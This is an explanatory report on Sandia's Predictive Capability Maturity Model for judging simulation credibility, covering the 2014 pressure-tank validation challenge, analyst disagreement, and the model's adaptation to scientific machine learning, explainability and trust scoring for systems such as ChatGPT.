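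### Different answers about the same tanks

Two careful teams can do all the work the PCMM calls for and still reach different answers. Sandia's 2014 challenge gave an idea of how large such differences can be. According to *The 2014 Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge*, every team received the same data, models, code and safety requirement, and had to present evidence about the quality of its predictions to support a decision.

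In the story, a company stores "Mystery Liquid" under pressure in 450 tanks. No tank has failed, but one exceeded a safety specification during routine testing, and the company wants to know whether to replace the tanks. To meet the requirement, the stress in a tank's wall must have a probability below 0.001 of exceeding the metal's yield strength, beyond which the metal deforms permanently.

Ten groups presented responses at the workshop, according to Hu, Carnes and Orient, in *Introduction*. Hu (2015), in *The 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop and the ASME VV&UQ Journal*, listed six of the results by letter:

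| Group | Probability of failure | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.0075 and 0.0068 | High uncertainty |
| C | Between 0 and 0.0034 | A range, with no single best estimate |
| D | 0.0000000000000005 (5 × 10^-16) | 99 percent confidence |
| E | 0 | Low credibility of the simulation |
| F | No prediction | Data too poor |

Group A's probability, 0.0075, is about 15 trillion times group D's, 5 × 10^-16. The safety margins differ much less. If the gap between strength and stress followed a normal distribution (a bell curve), the average gap would be 2.4 standard deviations for group A and about 8 for group D. Moderate disagreements about the average and the spread can therefore produce enormous disagreements about the probability of a rare failure. But the groups also disagreed about whether the probability was below 0.001, which is what the company needed to know. Hu's poster, *The 2014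 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop*, reports that the participants split between replacing the tanks, keeping them and making no decision.

Group C's range matches the result of a team from Virginia Tech, which included Roy and, as a consultant, Oberkampf. In *Probability Bounds Analysis Applied to the Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Problem*, Choudhary, Voyles and colleagues (2016) say they tried to avoid any assumption they could not defend, even if this made the uncertainty much larger. They gave each randomly varying input a probability distribution. If they didn't know an input's value, they gave it a range and did not treat any value in the range as more likely than another. They chose 50 combinations of the unknown values and ran the model 200 times for each, with random draws of the varying inputs. This gave 50 probability curves for the maximum stress, and they used the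 outermost curves as bounds.

They then widened the bounds to allow for numerical error, which was the largest source of uncertainty, and for disagreement between the model and experiments. Nobody had measured the stress in the tanks, only how far the walls moved, so they used simulations to convert the movements into stresses. Their experimental stresses therefore depended partly on the model they were testing. Finally, they compared the predicted stress with the yield strength, for which they had ten measurements, all from one tank.

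Choudhary and colleagues estimated that the probability of failure was between 0 and 0.0034. The upper end is more than three times the limit, so they concluded that the tanks were not safe. They conceded that one could also conclude the tanks may be safe, because the lower end meets the requirement. Their verdict is better understood as "not shown to be safe", which is a sensible standard for a pressurized tank but doesn't mean that the tanks were likely to fail. They also said that the conclusion depended strongly on the scarce data for yield strength. They estimated that their analysis would have taken about 1.6 million processor-hours with a real simulation instead of the fast substitute that the challenge supplied.

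Hu attributed the variety to different methods, priorities and amounts of time. *Summary of the 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop* (Schroeder, Hu and colleagues, 2016) compared five published responses and found significant differences in how the teams approached every verification, validation and uncertainty activity. Hu called all six answers valid and said there was no "right" one. This is a fair comment on methods, but a company can't act on all six answers.

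*ASME V&V challenge problem* describes how one Sandia team mapped its evidence onto the PCMM table to judge the credibility of its prediction. Hu identified the groups only by letter, so his list does not show which number was the team's or whether using the PCMM brought it closer to the others.

### Four beams and three analysts

Glickman and Romero wanted to find the causes of such disagreements. They point out that the PCMM covers many aspects of a simulation, but hardly anyone had formally studied the judgment of the people who run it. They gave Sandia analysts a problem about metal beams fixed at one end and loaded at the other. In tests, four beams had bent by 0.1730, 0.1589, 0.1564 and 0.1599 units. The analysts had to estimate the chance that another beam would bend by more than 0.1813. The analysts then repeated the task with two more sets of four tests from the same population.

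Participant M, a statistician, assumed nothing about how the deflections varied and considered only whether each beam had passed the threshold. No beam in any of the three sets had, so M's estimates are the same for each set. If the true chance of passing the threshold is p, the chance that four beams all stay below it is (1 − p)^4. M's central estimate is the value of p that makes this 0.5, which is about 0.16. The upper bound with 90 percent confidence is the value that makes it 0.1, which is about 0.44.

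Participants S and T assumed that the deflections followed a normal distribution. S used Bayesian inference to find the range of normal curves that could plausibly have produced the four results. T used other statistical methods to generate 5,000 possible curves and calculated how much of each lay beyond the threshold. A simpler, standard calculation on the same assumption gives a chance of about 5 percent for the first set, 1.4 percent for the second and 0.2 percent for the third. The beams came from the same population, so the differences are due to chance. M's method avoids such differences, but its upper bound of 44 percent would not help a manufacturer much.

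Glickman and Romero concluded that the assumption of a normal distribution explained most of the gap between M's upper bound and the others. They traced the choice of method to each person's background. M's training had stressed stating assumptions openly, and S had learned Bayesian methods first. T had the least formal training in statistics and used methods a colleague suggested. After seeing M's solution, S said it would be good to try first, since it might settle the matter without further assumptions.

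The study is too small to show how common or how large such effects are. Glickman and Romero had hoped for six participants working alone, but they interviewed only three, who met regularly to compare their methods. This may explain why the analysts' uncertainty ranges overlapped, when experts' ranges in earlier challenges often did not. S had also generated the test data, and T had some sense that they came from a normal distribution. The study concentrated on a part of the problem that did not require a simulation. Still, the fact that three colleagues differed this much over four numbers makes it easier to see how separate teams with a complicated model could differ by many orders of magnitude.

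The original PCMM gives some protection against this, because level 3 for uncertainty quantification allows no significant assumptions. The fourth generation's descriptors for uncertainty cover whether analysts have identified the uncertainties, separated the two kinds and calculated their effects, but they don't mention assumptions. An analyst who reports 0.2 percent and another who reports 16 percent could therefore earn the same score. Outside reviewers might notice the difference if they know to look for it.

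In *Evaluation and Demonstration of Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification (PCMQ) Method*, Lane, Gorman and colleagues raise a similar concern about software for nuclear reactors. They argue that expert judgment may be enough to decide whether a tool is good enough for established uses, but not for the first reactor of a new kind. Sandia's hardest cases resemble the new reactor because the experts have few past results to check their judgment against.

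### From spreadsheet to software

Sandia kept using the PCMM after the trials. *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)* (Mullins, Beghini and colleagues, 2018) provides standard slides for assessment meetings, and Beghini and Mullins still listed a PIRT as a prerequisite in 2019. That September, Sandia staff took the method to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where Eckert helped teach a one-day class with a worked example (*Introduction to using the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)*, 2019).

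By May 2020 Sandia was also replacing the spreadsheets with software. *Credibility Framework* (Orient, Clay and Verstraete, 2020) describes a program in which assessors attach files of evidence to each item, so anyone who doubts a score can open the file behind it. The thermal-mechanical team had asked for such a store of evidence in 2013. The program also records each assessor's role and can average several people's scores. Averaging is convenient, but it hides the disagreement that teams were supposed to record as a range under the fourth generation of the model.

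Teams can change the elements and levels to suit a project, and a quick design study need not go through the same process as a weapon qualification. This responds to the complaints about cost but makes scores from different projects even harder to compare. The version that Orient and colleagues showed had the original six elements, without the separate rows for customers and experimental data. By 2020, some high-consequence programs at Sandia had begun to adopt the software. Its developers described PCMM evidence as quantitative but "circumstantial", because Sandia can validate a model under only a handful of conditions but must use it under many more.

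## How did Sandia adapt the model to machine learning?

Oberkampf and colleagues wrote the PCMM for simulations based on equations, whereas a neural network learns from examples. A network is a chain of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes the weights until the outputs match the examples. The 2007 table puts entirely empirical models at level 0 for physics, so a network trained only on data would score 0 in that row however well it predicted. (This is an inference from the table's wording.) Pilch's 2006 scale for physics was more lenient, and an empirical model seems to rate above its bottom level as long as nobody extrapolates far with the model.

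The two verification rows cause a different problem because a network trained only on data has no governing equations, no grid to refine, and usually no theoretical order of convergence to compare with.

Sandia's researchers began with scientific machine learning (SciML). *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications* (Acquesta, 2024) describes SciML as machine learning that replaces, complements or imitates scientific simulation. In one early project, the team followed the PCMM to assess a network that classifies signals from non-destructive tests of the stockpile (Sandia National Laboratories, *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning*, 2021). They wanted to separate the aleatory uncertainty in the network's results, such as measurement noise, from the epistemic uncertainty.

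### Replacing the rows

Erin Acquesta, a Sandia mathematician, and her colleagues kept the number of elements at six but changed four of them. The table shows her 2024 version, with guiding questions adapted from Sandia News' *Ensure machine learning results are accurate*.

| 2007 element | Element for machine learning | Guiding question |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | Data representation | Do the data represent the population for training, testing and validation? |
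| Physics and material model fidelity | Domain awareness | Which physical phenomena must the model preserve, and does it capture them? |
| Code verification and solution verification | Code and solution evaluation | Can the team assure the quality of the software? |
| None | Explainability | Can the team explain the model's solutions to its customers? |
| Model validation | Validation | Do predictions agree with real data that the team did not use in training? |
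| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | Uncertainty quantification | Which sources of uncertainty can the team reduce or eliminate, and which can it not? |

Data replace geometry because a network gets its patterns from data. Gaps in data can be harder to notice than gaps in geometry. An engineer may notice that a bolt is missing from a drawing but can't see at a glance that ten thousand test records include no cold days. Domain awareness is broader than physics because teams apply machine learning to non-physical systems too and have other principles to preserve, as Oldfield (2023) explains in *Scientific ML for National Security*. For example, a model of an epidemic shouldn't create or lose people.

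The element names vary between versions, and in one case the difference changes what is assessed. Sandia News calls the verification element "code correctness" and describes it only in terms of software quality. Bug-free software can still stop training at a poor set of weights, so a team that followed this wording could miss the error that solution verification is supposed to catch. Acquesta's "code and solution evaluation" covers both, although she counts it among the hardest elements to define. Merging the two rows would also require a new version of the cap that verification scores place on validation and uncertainty quantification.

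### Trust, and explanations of black boxes

Acquesta distinguishes credibility, trustworthiness and trust, which people often use interchangeably. *Credibility* is the technical basis of a model, which consists of verification, validation, uncertainty quantification and the quality of its data. *Trustworthiness* is a state of the model in which its developers know and allow for its biases and can explain its results. *Trust* is a state of the decision maker who uses the model's predictions. Credibility should lead to trustworthiness, which may lead to trust, but she warns that people can trust a model whose credibility nobody has established.

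Explainability does not fit neatly into this scheme, because Acquesta makes it an element of credibility but also part of her definition of trustworthiness. Goode, Acquesta and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations*, offer a way around this. The developer needs to know whether the method of explanation is technically sound, and the decision maker needs an explanation that is fit to use. Katherine Goode, a Sandia statistician, and her colleagues proposed four levels:

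| Criterion | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for choosing a black box over a simpler model | Not required | Partial | Required | Rigorous |
| Explanations | None | Some, local or global | Local and global, applied and assessed | Local and global, comprehensively applied and assessed |
| Review | Judgment only | Informal, internal | Formal, by people outside the team but inside the institution | Independent, from outside the institution |
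| Assumption that the model uses scientifically reasonable relationships | Relied on | Many strong assumptions | Some assumptions | No significant assumptions |

A local explanation covers one prediction, and a global explanation covers the whole model. The review criterion clears up the 2007 report's confusion about who should review work at level 2, at least for explanations.

Goode and colleagues caution that explanations are approximations of the model and need checking too. Suppose a method explains a prediction by fitting a straight line to the network's outputs for similar inputs. If the outputs curve sharply there, the line may misidentify which input mattered. Even an accurate explanation describes only what the network does, which may not be how the world works. This makes level 3 very demanding, because a team has to remove its significant assumptions about the network's reasoning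 using tools that rest on their own assumptions.

The levels were still "proposed" in March 2025, when Goode, Acquesta and colleagues noted in *Evaluating the Maturity Level of Scientific Machine Learning Explainability* that research on assessing explanations was growing slowly.

### A network inside an epidemic model

Acquesta's main example starts with a standard model of infectious disease, which divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infectious (I) and the recovered (R). Acquesta, Portone and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Efficacy of Universal Differential Equations to Learn Missing Dynamics*, list what it leaves out: people differ in behavior, they don't mix evenly, and they respond to an outbreak with quarantine, distancing and masks. To correct one omission, the researchers added a quarantined group (Q) and let a small neural network supply the unknown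 rate q at which infectious people enter it:

- Susceptible: dS/dt = −βSI/N
- Infectious: dI/dt = βSI/N − γI − q(S, I, R)I
- Quarantined: dQ/dt = q(S, I, R)I − δQ
- Recovered: dR/dt = γI + δQ

Here β is the rate of transmission, and γ and δ are the rates at which infectious and quarantined people recover. The four right-hand sides add up to zero, so the total population stays constant whatever the network outputs. The researchers applied domain awareness by keeping the parts of the model they understood and using the network only for the part they didn't.

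The correction can reduce model-form error, which comes from using the wrong equations, but it adds uncertainty about the network's weights, its size and structure, and the numerical result of its training. The uncertainty in β, γ and δ remains, as does any error in the equations that the network leaves uncorrected. Acquesta concludes that a network can lower one kind of uncertainty while adding others, so the total need not fall.

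This can affect a forecast, as an example with invented numbers shows. Early in an outbreak, almost everyone is susceptible, and infections grow at a daily rate of about β − γ − q. If β is 0.5, γ is 0.1 and q is 0.1, the rate is 0.3. It is also 0.3 if β is 0.6, γ is still 0.1 and q is 0.2, so someone who counts only infections can't tell the two cases apart. But if the government ends quarantine, q falls to zero and the rates become 0.4 and 0.5. Ten days later, the second forecast is about 2.7 times the first.

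More measurements help but may not be enough. In *Data-Driven Model-Form Uncertainty with Bayesian Statistics and Neural Differential Equations*, Acquesta, Portone and colleagues (2022) generated artificial data from a known quarantine model and gave the learning procedure 50 days of noise-free numbers for infectious, recovered and quarantined people. Although the network had only 51 weights, the best fit depended on the starting guess, and several combinations of parameters reproduced the data. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because different weights can produce the same function, but it matters when two fits agree for 50 days and then diverge.

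In a recorded talk, Acquesta described other tests with artificial data, in which the procedure found the correct parameters from limited observations. It failed when the researchers supplied only the number of people who had recovered by the end, because too many different outbreaks lead to the same final number.

Universal approximation theorems, which people sometimes cite to defend neural networks, prove that a large enough network can come as close as desired to any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. Suitable weights therefore exist, but training may stop at worse ones, and several sets of weights may fit scarce data equally well. Acquesta therefore calls the theorem a necessary condition that is not sufficient in practice.

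Bays, Portone and colleagues concluded in *Model-Form Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Modeling with Differential Equations* that the method was promising but that calibrating such networks robustly would take significant advances. In *Stochastic Universal Differential Equations for Epidemiological Modeling*, Armah-Bonney (2026) has since added randomness to the method and obtained well-calibrated uncertainty intervals for a simulated COVID-19 outbreak in the San Francisco Bay Area. The test compared the intervals with another simulation's results, so it shows that the method can reproduce the spread of those results, but not that the intervals would hold for a real epidemic.

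### A fast copy of an airfoil simulation

*Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions* (Kirsch, Rider and Fathi, 2024) applied the modified elements to a surrogate, a fast approximate model trained on the results of a slower one. The slower model simulated air flow over a standard wing section, the NACA 0012. The surrogate network took two inputs, the wing's angle to the air and the Reynolds number (which compares the air's inertia with its viscosity), and predicted the coefficients of lift and drag. The researchers trained it on simulations at three Reynolds numbers and at angles from −10 to 10 degrees. They avoided steeper angles, partly because the air begins to separate from the wing at those angles and some simulations failed to converge.

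In cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing, the network's typical error was around 0.0001. This measures how closely the network copied the simulation. Suppose the true lift coefficient is 1.00, the simulation gives 0.95 and the network gives 0.9501. The network is within 0.0001 of the simulation, but its prediction is wrong by about 0.05. Kirsch and colleagues therefore also compared the network with wind tunnel measurements. Their slides, *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-based Surrogate Model Prediction* (2024), describe the error relative to those measurements as moderate and attribute most of it to the original simulation.

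For the uncertainty in this comparison they extended a formula from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME):

U_val = √(U_num² + U_input² + U_D² + U_surr²)

The terms are the simulation's numerical uncertainty, its input uncertainty, the experimental uncertainty and a new one, the surrogate's uncertainty. If the numerical and experimental terms are 3 and 4 and the others are zero, the total is 5, the square root of 3² + 4². Adding a surrogate term of 1 raises the total only to about 5.1, so an accurate surrogate adds little uncertainty.

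Kirsch and colleagues estimated the surrogate term by running the network 100 times and comparing the largest prediction at each angle with the average. This captures random variation between training runs but not an error that every run shares. If all the networks miss the same bend in the lift curve because the data are sparse there, their predictions will be similar and the term will be small. The researchers also left out input uncertainty for lack of time and resources, though they acknowledged it could be significant. They wrote a datasheet recording the training data's sources and limits, which a later user would need to judge whether the surrogate suits another purpose.

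In a follow-up, *Wholistic Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model in an Aerodynamics Application*, Kirsch, Rider and Fathi widened the range of conditions and compared the network's performance near the edge of its training data with that further inside. This comparison matters for design work because a program that searches for the best design may well end up at the edge.

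### Sixteen recommendations and no scores

*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) makes 16 recommendations for scientific machine learning. John Jakeman works at Sandia, and his three co-authors work at universities. The paper cites the PCMM as a precedent for building confidence gradually, but it offers guidance rather than a scoring table.

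Jakeman and colleagues explain why networks are hard to verify. Most networks have no known rate of convergence. There is also no general procedure for refining one, since a developer can make it wider or deeper or give it more data. Because training can settle on a poor solution, the error may stop falling even when the developer does all three. They recommend testing whether a method can recover a known answer from artificial data, then repeating the training with different data samples, random seeds and starting guesses. They consider the usual practice of checking a trained network on held-back data insufficient, because it does not show how the error changes with more data or a larger network.

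They also distinguish training from calibration, using Greenland's Humboldt Glacier as an example. A network first learns from simulations how the ice's thickness and its friction with the ground determine its speed. The scientists then keep the network's weights fixed and adjust the friction until the predicted speeds match the observed ones. For validation they need further observations, such as recent movement of the line where the ice begins to float, though a forecast for 2100 still extrapolates beyond all of these data.

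Jakeman and colleagues make documentation central, whereas Oberkampf and colleagues left it out of the PCMM's scores. This seems right for SciML, because a reviewer can't reconstruct a network without its data, settings and random seeds. Jakeman and colleagues also want developers to compare a new model with simpler and conventional alternatives, which the PCMM does not require. They cite a review of 76 papers on machine learning for fluid equations, 79 percent of which claimed an advantage over standard methods based on comparisons with weak ones. The comparison would also help a team answer Goode's question of why it needs a black box.

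The adaptation differs most from the PCMM in validation. Jakeman and colleagues make deciding whether a model is accurate enough part of validation, whereas the PCMM leaves that decision to the project. They advise developers to collect more training data or refine the model until its accuracy is satisfactory. They insist on independent validation data, but the data become less independent each time a team uses them to decide whether to change the model. After enough rounds, the team has in effect calibrated the model to the validation data.

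### What would carry over to language models and agents?

In all these examples, the output is a number that somebody can measure or simulate. Goode and colleagues left open whether their levels would suit machine learning in general. Another Sandia-led group built a separate scale, the Trust Calibration Maturity Model, with levels from 1 to 4. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) applies it to ChatGPT and to PhaseNet, a neural network that detects earthquake waves.

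| Dimension | ChatGPT with GPT-4, answering nuclear science questions | PhaseNet, detecting waves from Italian earthquakes |
|---|---|---|
| Performance characterization | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

As in the PCMM, an assessor first defines the task, and a high performance score means that people know how well the system performs, not that it performs well. ChatGPT ranked highly on general tests but got only a 2, because its evaluators had not tested it systematically on nuclear science and it gave users no measure of uncertainty. Steinmetz and colleagues found only one public set of nuclear questions, which had 100 items. If a system answered 80 of them correctly, its score would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, even if the questions perfectly represented an analyst's work.

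The requirements to test on independent data and state the intended use would also apply to any language model. Deciding whether a new case lies inside the tested conditions would be much harder. An engineer can mark the airfoil's tested angles and Reynolds numbers on a graph, but questions in English can't be graphed in a comparable way. Data representation and explainability also depend on access to the model. ChatGPT's weights are private, which contributed to its score of 1 for transparency. Steinmetz and colleagues also point out that a language model's explanation of its answer often doesn't match the process that produced the answer, so Goode's caution about explanations applies more strongly to language models.

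An agent, which carries out a series of actions, needs a different quantity of interest, such as the share of tasks it completes without doing anything forbidden. Accuracy on single steps can be misleading. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and failures are independent, a 100-step task succeeds only about 37 percent of the time. It also makes sense to test the whole system. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an independent team examine a learned component together with its data pipeline and settings, and attack it as an adversary would. The PCMM has no element for adversaries. This is a serious gap for an agent that reads emails from strangers, though the omission is understandable for a simulation of heat in metal.

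### The certification goal

Acquesta's 2024 slides set out a five-year goal for Sandia of moving "towards a trusted AI certification process". In *Toward Certifying Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Darling, Milewicz and colleagues (2024) described such a process as a research goal and called current credibility methods "necessary but insufficient for certification". They planned to test models throughout development, as software engineers test code, and to set yes-or-no thresholds for properties such as uncertainty and drift in the data. Certification needs such thresholds, which the PCMM does not set.

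Sandia's public accounts from 2025 and 2026 give no sign that a certification procedure is in use. Sandia Lab News' *Sandia showcases trusted AI solutions at AI+ Expo* (2026) describes design tools, language models that protect sensitive data and a virtual reality demonstration. Sandia News' *AI and Computing* lists new governance and an internal chat tool among Sandia's accomplishments, but no certification. Sandia may have an unpublished internal procedure, and five years from 2024 would be 2029.

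Engineers outside Sandia are also working on a standard. An ASME subcommittee on machine learning is now building a credibility framework, and Acquesta has helped write definitions for ASME's standards committee. The subcommittee's chair, Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, objects that most existing frameworks rely on experience and expert judgment, and so may miss kinds of error that nobody has seen before. In *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, Kaizer proposes starting from axioms that any credible model must satisfy, then checking that a model satisfies each one. He regards physics-based models as a special case of data-driven ones, in which people have knowledge beyond the current data. If his approach works, engineers could use one framework for both kinds of model. However, Kaizer limits his proposal to models that predict physical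 values, which excludes most uses of language models.
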